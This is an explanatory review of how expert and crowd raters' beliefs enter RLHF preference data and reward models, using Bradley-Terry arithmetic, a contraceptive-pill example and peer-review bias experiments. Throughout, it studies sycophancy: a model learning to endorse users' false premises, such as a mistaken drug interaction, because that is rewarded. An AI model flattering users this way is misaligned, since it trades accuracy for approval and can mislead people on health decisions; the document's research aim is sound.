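# Agreement, anchoring and confirmation bias among expert evaluators

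## How raters' judgements become training data, and the biases in question

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of that adjustment relies on human judgement. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, and the records of their choices are called preference data.

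Raters have beliefs of their own, and they can usually see what the user believes. If they favour answers that agree with either belief, the model learns to favour such answers too. One result is sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define in essence as endorsing a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. One proposed remedy is to use domain experts, who have professional training and practice in the field they judge, instead of crowdworkers, who are paid raters recruited without regard to such training.

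Suppose a user who takes the combined contraceptive pill has just started amoxicillin. She believes antibiotics stop the pill from working and asks how long she should use condoms. Doctors warned of this for years, but current guidance limits the warning to rifampicin and a few related antibiotics. One answer accepts her premise and tells her to use condoms throughout the course and for a week afterwards. Another corrects it, explaining that amoxicillin does not weaken the pill and that she needs extra protection only if the drug causes vomiting or severe diarrhoea. A rater who knows no pharmacology has little reason to mark down the first answer, which is polite, cautious and responsive to her question.

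### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors also ranked four to nine machine-written answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, each with a winner and a loser.

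From these pairs OpenAI fitted a reward model: a language model with its last layer removed, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The fitting rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

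When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is one half. As the gap between the rewards widens, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-reward answer approaches one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which fits the gaps to the raters' choices as closely as possible. The calculation uses only those choices and no pharmacological evidence, so if 70 per cent of raters choose the answer that accepts the false drug interaction, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of that answer.

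The label also doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that developers typically ask raters which output is better and give them limited instructions, which leaves raters wide latitude. In their example, a tired user asks for health advice. A rater may care most about accuracy, sending the user to a doctor, or calming her down, and each priority leads to a different choice. In the pill example, a rater might choose the accepting answer because she believes the warning, wants to respect the user's caution, or thinks the answer reads better, and the label would be the same in each case.

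In the last step, which involves no raters, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point so that it doesn't drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward. Suppose the language model accepted the user's premise half the time before this step. With a gap of 0.85, it would accept it 70 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 93 per cent at β = 3.

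Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated setting for testing psychiatric consultations, used this method with expert raters. Clinicians saw five candidate assessments of each case on which the automated evaluator had low confidence, and their judgement was used to sort the candidates into chosen and rejected ones for the evaluator's next round of training. This method still trains the model on the clinicians' view of a good consultation, but more directly.

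### Who the raters are

The early public datasets came from crowdworkers and volunteers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the low quality of HH-RLHF (2022) and Open Assistant (2023) to limited checks on the people who labelled them. OpenAI was more selective for InstructGPT, screening contractors before hiring about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

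As part of that screen, OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of texts themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, both in flagging sensitive material and in ranking answers. They also graded the candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective, with a soft cutoff at 75 per cent agreement. A candidate whose standards were sensible but different from the researchers' could therefore fail before labelling any training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and did not claim that these were the right people.

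The instructions mattered too. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. On the pill prompt, a rater who puts helpfulness first has some justification for choosing the answer that gives the user the information she asked for. The evaluation guidelines would have steered the same rater the other way, because under them a good answer should refute a false premise.

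It is harder to tell how much difference the screening itself made. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. Those raters agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent in the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The screening therefore does not seem to have selected raters with unusual preferences. But the comparison covered ordinary customer prompts, and two groups can agree on which model writes better while disagreeing about a false medical claim.

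Screening by agreement later became standard advice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes two common tests: agreement among labellers and agreement between labellers and experts. The second is used to keep only labellers who often agree with the experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further step, in which labellers with high agreement are selected as "super raters". When labellers are chosen for agreeing with experts, the experts' beliefs shape the data even if crowdworkers supply every label.

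Much recent work uses specialists as raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Those subsets make up 54 per cent of the data. Some of these specialists needed only a degree, so not all of them are domain experts in the full sense of having both training and practice. Three to five people independently rated each pair of responses, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a short written reason. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

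The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. This removes careless labels, but also well-informed dissent. If four of five pharmacists learned the old rule about antibiotics and choose the accepting answer, the fifth, who is right, becomes the outlier, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the false answer. The finished data has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the team acknowledges that this is partly due to the filter. The kappa measures how consistent the remaining raters were, not whether they were correct. The science subset scored no higher than the general one, which had no special entry requirement.

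These labels are used to train working models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took about 40,000 of the 82,000 pairs used to train its reward model from HelpSteer3. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 examples, each a prompt with three answers, all labelled by company staff with relevant professional expertise. In MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, two raters with a graduate degree in the domain and two crowdworkers judged each of the 10,461 pairs.

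Medicine has the largest expert panels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of responses or advised on them. When OpenAI announced its products for hospitals, it reported more than 260 physicians and 600,000 reviewed outputs, and said their feedback had "directly informed model training". The trade publication TechTarget reported that the number of reviewed responses had passed 700,000 by the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Neither count separates comparisons between answers from other kinds of review. Physicians' beliefs also enter through the marking criteria they write. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. An automated grader applies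 these criteria, so a mistaken one would lower a correct answer's score every time it was graded.

These clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time when they judged whether a response about mental health, emotional reliance or suicide was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Because they sometimes disagreed despite their professional training, it matters which experts a company hires.

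Crowdsourced judgements are also still used. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote. Arena's voters differ from hired raters in expertise, and also because they judge answers to their own prompts, which is author-coupled labelling. A user who believes that amoxicillin stops the contraceptive pill from working, for example, also decides whether an answer correcting that belief wins. HelpSteer3's raters judged answers to other people's prompts, which is independent labelling. InstructGPT's contractors mostly did the same, since about 27,000 of the 33,000 prompts behind its reward model came from customers.

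### Agreement bias and the habits of mind behind it

Agreement bias is a tendency to rate an answer higher than its quality warrants because it agrees with the rater's beliefs. A pharmacist who prefers the correcting answer because it is correct is doing her job, even though the answer matches her belief. She shows agreement bias if she gives the answer extra credit for that match, for instance by forgiving a dangerous omission that she would have penalized in an answer she disagreed with.

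Shapira and colleagues separate two sources of this tilt. In self-agreement, the rater favours an answer because it matches her own belief, as when a doctor who still holds the old rule prefers the answer that accepts it. In siding with the user, the rater favours an answer because it endorses the view in the prompt, whatever she believes herself. A doctor who knows the rule is obsolete may still find the correction blunt and the accepting answer kinder. Both doctors choose the same answer on the original prompt. If the prompt is reversed, so that the user says, correctly, that amoxicillin doesn't affect the pill, the doctor with the outdated belief will favour the answer that contradicts the user, while the one who sides with users will again favour the answer that agrees. Reversing the prompt doesn't help under author-coupled labelling, because the rater's belief and the user's are the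 same. Showing how the two sources enter the reward requires a formal model.

Anchoring and confirmation bias are older ideas from psychology that describe how a judgement goes wrong before it becomes a rating. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a value or claim met early, so that later judgements stay too close to it. Martínez and Martínez (2026) stress in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that even irrelevant anchors, such as random numbers, can shift people's estimates. If the user had written that amoxicillin halves the pill's protection, a rater who would have put the loss at zero without seeing that claim might put it at "a little" instead, and prefer an answer that concedes a small risk over one that denies it.

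Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of a belief already held. For example, a rater who suspects that antibiotics make contraceptive pills less effective might look up reports of pregnancies during antibiotic treatment and stop searching after finding some. HelpSteer3 raters were allowed to search the internet, which can help a rater who lacks knowledge but also gives one who already has a hunch plenty of material to support it. Anchoring and confirmation bias can both produce agreement bias, and they affect the label in the same way, which is one reason they are hard to distinguish in clinical studies.

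### The argument for experts

There is a strong case for hiring experts, because a reward model can score the correction higher only if enough raters recognise it as one. Suppose every rater votes honestly for the answer she thinks true, and that, to use invented figures, 30 per cent of crowdworkers but 90 per cent of pharmacists know the current guidance. The fitted reward is then 0.85 higher for the false answer when crowdworkers rate, and about 2.2 higher for the true answer when pharmacists do. The pharmacists are just as inclined to prefer what they already believe, but more of them believe the true answer. Hiring experts may therefore be enough for a developer whose main problem is ignorance among raters.

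There is some evidence in favour of using specialists. Reward models trained on Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference dataset scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, roughly ten points above the best earlier results. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the better answer. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and contained longer conversations, so the improvement can't be credited to the specialists alone.

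However, reviews of medical diagnostic error, as Martínez and Martínez summarise them, attribute more failures to premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) and related biases than to missing knowledge. If the same is true of rating, experts will make mistakes that further training in pharmacology would not prevent.

Expertise may also change which source of agreement bias matters most. A crowdworker who has never heard of a drug interaction can side with the user or anchor on the premise, but she has no belief of her own for an answer to match. A pharmacist has a view on nearly every prompt in her field, and probably holds it with more confidence. This does little harm where the profession has settled a matter correctly, but where it is divided or has settled the matter wrongly, the reward model may learn the opinions of whichever experts the company hired, and users will have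 little means of noticing. Researchers need to test whether knowledge makes raters fairer to answers that contradict them, or only makes the beliefs they reward more likely to be true.

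## A model of how raters' beliefs enter the reward

A rater's mistaken belief does the most damage when many raters share it, or when the rater is also the user who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a bias in raters' choices becomes a bias in the reward, and when that bias changes the trained language model. Their main results concern the Bradley-Terry model, which makes assumptions about raters that are not obvious from its short formula.

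### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The model is easiest to use in log-odds. These are the natural logarithm of an answer's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. They are positive for a likely winner, negative for a likely loser and 0 for an even split. If P is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the model becomes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds must therefore add across comparisons. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A must beat C about 84 per cent of the time.

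Real choices can break this rule by forming cycles, which no set of rewards can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because different qualities decide different comparisons. A rater comparing three answers about the pill might choose A over B because it is kinder, B over C because it is more accurate, and C over A because it is shorter.

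The model also assumes that raters differ because of independent personal biases. In the derivation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), each rater adds a bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if those biases are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This is a reasonable way to describe tiredness or a dislike of bullet points, but it poorly describes a rule that a whole generation of doctors learned at medical school, because that shared belief pushes many raters towards the same answer.

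More labels reduce the effect of independent biases that centre on a stable preference, but not the effect of a persistent shift in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out the arithmetic, averaging the choice probabilities of raters in different states and fitting the reward model to that average. The paper proposes a hypothesis about stress among raters and doesn't test it on real labels, but the same arithmetic applies if raters differ in belief.

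*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, including the identity of the rater. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry fitting with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the students who needed the information much more.

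On an expert panel, a mistaken majority can outvote its well-informed members in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the result.

These differences are difficult to recover afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. *MiCRo* (2025) treats a mixed population as several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward function, on the grounds that one function cannot capture everyone's preferences. Developers have more options if they recorded who gave each label. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of decisions in mental healthcare, uses a version of the model with separate parameters for each clinician. That preserves the differences between clinicians but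 doesn't show which of them is right.

### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues consider a prompt with a false premise and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct her. The mean reward gap is the average reward of the first group minus that of the second, so it is positive when agreeing answers receive more reward on average.

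Comparisons within a group cannot produce this gap when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose two answers both accept that amoxicillin weakens the pill, and raters prefer the warmer one. The reward model can learn from this that warmth is good, but it gets no information about whether accepting the premise is better than correcting it. Only a mixed pair, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, supplies that information. The authors therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

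B = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The average weights each pair of answers by how often the language model would write them before RLHF.

Their central theorem on reward learning is that, if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, B is positive exactly when the mean reward gap is positive. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward reproduces every choice probability, so in each mixed pair the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's reward equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives the mean reward gap on one side and B on the other, so the two are equal.

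If both answers to a prompt accept the false premise, a pharmacist can only pick the better-written one, and her knowledge of the drug doesn't affect the reward. A dataset could have excellent raters and still contain few mixed pairs on the questions where their expertise matters.

Agreement can also win most mixed comparisons while B is negative, because B averages log-odds, which gives heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the user about amoxicillin. Nine of them beat the correction 60 per cent of the time. The tenth tells her to stop taking the antibiotic, and raters prefer it to the correction only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative even when agreement wins nearly every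 comparison.

Real choices never fit the model perfectly, so a further theorem gives a threshold that B must exceed to guarantee a positive gap. The threshold is ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all real and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the threshold is about 0.22.

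Below the threshold, B and the mean reward gap can have opposite signs. In one constructed set of four answers, B is about +0.32 and the mean reward gap is about −0.07. When log-odds aren't additive, the rewards can't fit every comparison exactly, and comparisons within each group also affect the gap between groups. A small measured bias is therefore weak evidence about what the reward model will favour.

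### When optimisation amplifies agreement

A positive gap changes the language model only once training pushes it towards high-reward answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the idealised form of training described earlier, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When β is small, this condition reduces to a positive mean reward gap, meaning that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

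RLHF can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also interprets the result as showing that the direction of the effect depends on the bias in the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues measured a positive gap on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their test prompts in public reward models, and derived a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

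The average reward can mislead when optimisation is stronger. In the example with ten agreeing answers, the mean reward gap was −0.09, so very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. But if all the correcting answers have the same reward and the language model starts by agreeing half the time, at β = 1 it agrees about 57 per cent of the time, because training has almost eliminated the dangerous answer and made the other nine more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would have expected agreement to fall. The paper's own counterexample shows a reversal in the other direction, where a rare correcting answer with a very high reward reverses the trend as β grows.

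The size of the change also depends on how evenly the language model was split between the answers before training. If there is one agreeing answer and one disagreeing answer, and the agreeing one has a reward 0.26 higher, training at β = 3 raises agreement from 50 per cent to about 68 per cent. If the model agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training, the same training raises agreement to about 2 per cent. Raters' biases therefore matter most on questions where the model does not already strongly favour one answer, which are probably also the questions for which developers most want experts.

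Developers can get a similar effect without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If the model writes agreeing and correcting answers equally often, and every agreeing answer gets a higher reward than every correcting one, keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 94 per cent.

### The author-coupling conjecture

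These results take raters' choices as given. Shapira and colleagues offer the two explanations introduced earlier for why raters would favour agreement: siding with the user and self-agreement. For the first, they cite earlier work in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

If self-agreement contributes much to B, the bias should be strongest under author-coupled labelling, because the rater then always shares the user's error, while an independent rater might not. The paper therefore conjectures that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than independent labelling does.

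They did not test this conjecture. Their experiments scored answers with existing public reward models and did not compare ways of collecting labels. The conjecture also assumes that raters favor answers that agree with their own views. If raters choose answers that agree with the prompt mainly because those answers seem kinder, it should matter much less who wrote the prompt.

### A worked example

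The following example is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Shapira and colleagues. The user says that amoxicillin weakens the pill, one answer agrees, and the other corrects her. Three things affect a rater's choice:

- t is the weight of the truth, which favours the correction whatever the rater believes, for instance because that answer gives convincing evidence
- k is the strength of siding with the user, which favours the agreeing answer
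- s is the strength of self-agreement, which favours whichever answer matches the rater's own belief

The log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer are −t + k + s if she shares the user's error, and −t + k − s if she doesn't. With t = 0.8, k = 0.4 and s = 1.5, the log-odds are +1.1 and −1.9, so a rater who shares the error chooses the agreeing answer about 75 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't chooses it about 13 per cent.

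Suppose that 70 per cent of an independent pool shares the error. The agreeing answer then wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 56 per cent, of comparisons, which is a reward gap of about +0.26 in log-odds. If only 10 per cent share the error, as in a pool of well-informed pharmacists, the agreeing answer wins 19 per cent of comparisons and the gap is about −1.44. If the user judges the answers herself, everyone who rates this prompt shares the error, and the gap is +1.1.

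| Who judges the answers | s = 0 | s = 1.5 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters, 70% share the error | −0.40 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| Independent raters, 10% share the error | −0.40 | −1.44 | −1.85 |
| The user herself | −0.40 | +1.10 | +2.10 |

Without self-agreement, the pool's beliefs make no difference and the correction earns slightly more reward than the error. As s increases, the mostly mistaken pool rewards the error more and the mostly correct pool rewards the correction more. Self-agreement therefore strengthens the effect of the majority belief on the reward, at least when the pool leans clearly one way. If s grows without limit, every rater votes for her own belief, and the gaps approach +0.85 and −2.2, as in the earlier example of honest voting.

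Self-agreement therefore helps among the well-informed pharmacists, since removing it would shrink the correct answer's advantage from 1.44 to 0.40. But the 70 per cent row could equally describe a profession that hasn't caught up with new evidence, in which case confident experts would do more harm than hesitant ones.

With these values of t and k, raters' beliefs cannot decide the result if self-agreement, s, is less than 0.4, because the correction wins even when every rater shares the error. At s = 1.5 the agreeing answer wins once about 60 per cent of the pool shares the error, and at s = 2.5 once about 53 per cent does. On a well-settled question, hiring experts reduces the share of raters in error, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that experts also have a smaller s than crowdworkers.

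Studies of related problems show that raters' beliefs can change their labels. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites a case in which an evaluator gave positive feedback because she believed that an AI system had grasped a ball, when the system was only in front of the ball. Both works concern beliefs about the AI system, so a belief about a drug interaction may have a stronger or weaker effect.

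Trained reward models may also exaggerate a narrow majority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested reward models on MultiPref comparisons where raters disagreed. The gap between the two answers' rewards was about as large as on comparisons where raters agreed, even when the models had been trained on every rater's label. The 56 per cent majority in the example might therefore produce a reward gap well above +0.26.

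### Fixed positions and mirroring the user

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but not the rater's belief. But users often reveal their own beliefs in the prompt, so what the reward model can learn depends on whether the rater's belief is correlated with the user's.

Reversing the prompt, so that the user is right about amoxicillin, makes the difference visible. The agreeing answer is now the true one, so its log-odds are t + k + s with a rater who knows the guidance and t + k − s with a rater who holds the old rule. With the same invented values as before and s = 1.5, the agreeing answer has these advantages in reward:

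| Who judges the answers | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent raters, 10% hold the old rule | −1.44 | +2.05 |
| Independent raters, all hold the old rule | +1.10 | −0.30 |
| The user herself | +1.10 | +2.70 |

The well-informed independent raters reward the statement that amoxicillin does not make the pill less effective, whichever side the user takes. The independent raters who all hold the old rule reward the opposite statement, though only slightly when the user is right. In both cases, self-agreement leads the reward model to favour the raters' prevailing opinion, regardless of the user's view. Only k, the tendency to side with the user, raises the reward for agreeing with the user whatever the user believes.

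When users judge answers to their own prompts, their preference for answers that agree with them always favours the view in the prompt. This preference adds to k instead of teaching the reward model a fixed position, and the model can learn to favour agreement with whoever is asking. The pharmacist's belief is rewarded on the pharmacist's prompts and the patient's belief on the patient's, even if the two contradict each other.

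A test that uses only false premises cannot separate these outcomes. In the table, the old-rule raters and the user herself give the agreeing answer the same advantage, +1.10, when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues interpret a positive B as a preference for endorsing the user's stance rather than a tilt towards one side of a debate. That interpretation is correct for the user who judges her own prompt but mostly wrong for the old-rule raters, because they would tend to mark down an answer that agreed with a user who had the facts right.

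Other researchers have measured the two kinds of bias separately. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups. Overall agreement with people varied from model to model, but the groups' relative levels of agreement were consistent. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) measured a "framing gap", the average difference between a text's rating when the user says she likes it and its rating when she says she dislikes it. A reward model with strong fixed opinions but no tendency to mirror the user would have a framing gap of zero.

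Fixed positions and mirroring need different checks. To find fixed positions, a company can list the questions on which a profession is divided or has recently changed its mind, and compare the rewards given to the rival answers. It can't make such a list for mirroring, because the error varies with the user.

Independent labelling also separates the rater's belief from the user's only if raters and users differ. When pharmacists judge prompts that other pharmacists wrote, the rater and the writer will often share a misconception that is common in the profession. The labels then resemble author-coupled ones, even though nobody judged their own prompt.

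### When experts judge their own prompts

The worst case for experts may be one in which they are nearly always right. Suppose a company asks pharmacists to write questions from their own practice and then choose between answers, and nine in ten of their premises are true. Even if the pharmacists have no agreement bias, with k and s both zero, the answer that agrees with the prompt is the better one nine times out of ten. A reward model could therefore predict most of their choices by rewarding either accuracy or agreement with the user. With the earlier values of k and s, the pharmacists also prefer the agreeing answer in the remaining tenth of cases, so the data contain almost no evidence against rewarding agreement, which is the simpler rule.

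Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) describes it as reliance on a pattern that predicts well in the training data but doesn't match the intended task. Familiar examples in reward models are length, formatting and a confident tone, and optimising a language model against the reward can amplify them. Agreement with an expert's premise would be a similar shortcut. Agreeing would work for pharmacists but fail for lay users, who more often start from a false premise.

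This is an inference from how reward models learn, and it needs a direct test. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, raise a similar concern about preference data in general. They suggest that when a dataset contains many valid claims by users, it may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. They used an automated grader to score how much the answers in three public datasets validated the user. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the preferred answer was more often the more validating of the two than the less validating, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

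Existing data therefore contain the pattern that could produce the shortcut, though the raters were not experts. The margins also depend on the grader, and different graders agreed only moderately at best on which of two answers was more validating. More importantly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so they could not see whether a model would learn the association.

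The reward model might not learn to favour agreement with every user. It starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of pharmacology, and it may detect that the preferred answers are true as well as agreeable. If the data include even a few pharmacists who accept correction of their own mistakes, accuracy will predict those choices and agreement won't. Pharmacists also write differently from patients, so the reward model might learn to favour agreement only with people who sound like pharmacists. Most lay users would then be unaffected, except those who had picked up the vocabulary elsewhere, such as from a website.

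A test set drawn from the pharmacists' own prompts would not reveal the problem, because agreement would be the right response to nearly all of them. The developer would need prompts with the false premises that patients actually have, and answers that correct those premises.

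## Experiments that change a study's conclusion and keep its method

The model in the previous section does not show how strong self-agreement is among experts. Experiments on peer review can measure it, because journals routinely ask researchers to judge the quality of others' work. In the basic experiment, each reviewer receives one version of a manuscript, chosen at random. The versions describe the same procedure, often word for word, but report different results or name different authors. If reviewers of one version rate the method more highly, the method cannot be the cause of the difference.

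Changing a study's conclusion while keeping its method is a cleaner test of confirmation bias than comparing chatbot answers. A pharmacist should mark down an answer that is wrong about amoxicillin, because the wrong conclusion makes the answer worse. But an unwelcome result doesn't make a competent trial less competent, so a reviewer who gives its method a lower score needs some other reason.

### Mahoney's behaviourists

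*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) describes what was apparently the first controlled experiment on journal review. Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for good work. Critics had recently argued that rewards backfire because children lose interest in an activity once the prizes for it stop, but behaviourists firmly denied this.

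The manuscript reported an invented experiment on that question. Some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, others could play with the puzzles without reward, and a third group had no access to the puzzles. Weeks later, the experimenters recorded how much each group played. Mahoney swapped the data of the rewarded children with those of the children who had played without rewards, to turn a result that behaviourists would welcome into one they would dislike. Both versions reported equally clear effects, so a general liking for positive findings cannot explain a preference between them.

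A third group of reviewers saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted as supporting the behaviourist position in one group and as opposing it in the other. Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 acceptance.

| Version of the manuscript | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
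|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Reviewers rated the method 1.8 points lower, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation, when the results were unwelcome. Two reviewers commented on a discussion section they had not seen. One, who had read the welcome version, wrote that the discussion could hardly be far off the mark. The other, who had read the unwelcome version, could not think of anything the discussion might contain that would save the paper. Reviewers who saw no results recommended the paper about as warmly as those who saw welcome ones, which suggests that unwelcome results lowered reviewers' opinions more than welcome results raised them.

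The discussion section made no clear difference. Reviewers disliked the ambiguous results however the author interpreted them, and the version in which the author agreed with the reviewers got the lowest recommendation of any version. These experts seem to have responded to the data and given the author little credit for agreeing with them. But the groups had only 13 and 14 members, and clearer data might have made the author's interpretation more persuasive.

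The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake. It described eight children divided at random into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers of the welcome version (25 per cent) noticed the mistake, against 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome version (71 per cent). The difference is just significant at the 5 per cent level, and would not have been if one more reviewer of the welcome version had noticed. It also doesn't quite match the results from the other groups. Only 29 per cent of reviewers noticed the mistake in the ambiguous version that argued against behaviourism, though suspicion should have made them alert.

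The experiment has two larger weaknesses. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking about them. He also had no reviewers from the opposing camp, so he could not show that critics of rewards would have reversed the ratings. If the unwelcome result was harder to believe, reviewers on either side might have marked it down. The statistical support for the method ratings is also weak. A test across all five groups found no significant difference, and the planned comparisons of the welcome results with the unwelcome and ambiguous ones only just reached significance.

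Reviewers also overestimated how much they would agree. They expected their method ratings to correlate at about 0.69 with other reviewers' ratings, but the actual correlation was 0.03. The correlation for the final recommendation was 0.30. Mahoney warned that training might bring reviewers into agreement without making them fairer, because people who share a bias can agree perfectly. The same caution applies to preference datasets that discard the labels of raters who disagree with the majority.

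### Reviewers from opposing camps

An experiment can separate belief from a general preference for certain results by recruiting people who hold opposite beliefs. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) did this by surveying scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whose addresses came from organisations on each side. Each person judged a report of a ganzfeld experiment, a test of telepathy in which one person tries to send an image to another who sits in mild sensory isolation.

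The reports differed in whether they found evidence of telepathy and in whether the methods they described were good or poor. Good methods included, for instance, proper randomisation and judges who did not know which image was the target. Both camps gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their views. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant. A preference for positive findings would have pushed both camps in the same direction, so it cannot explain why each favoured reports that agreed with it.

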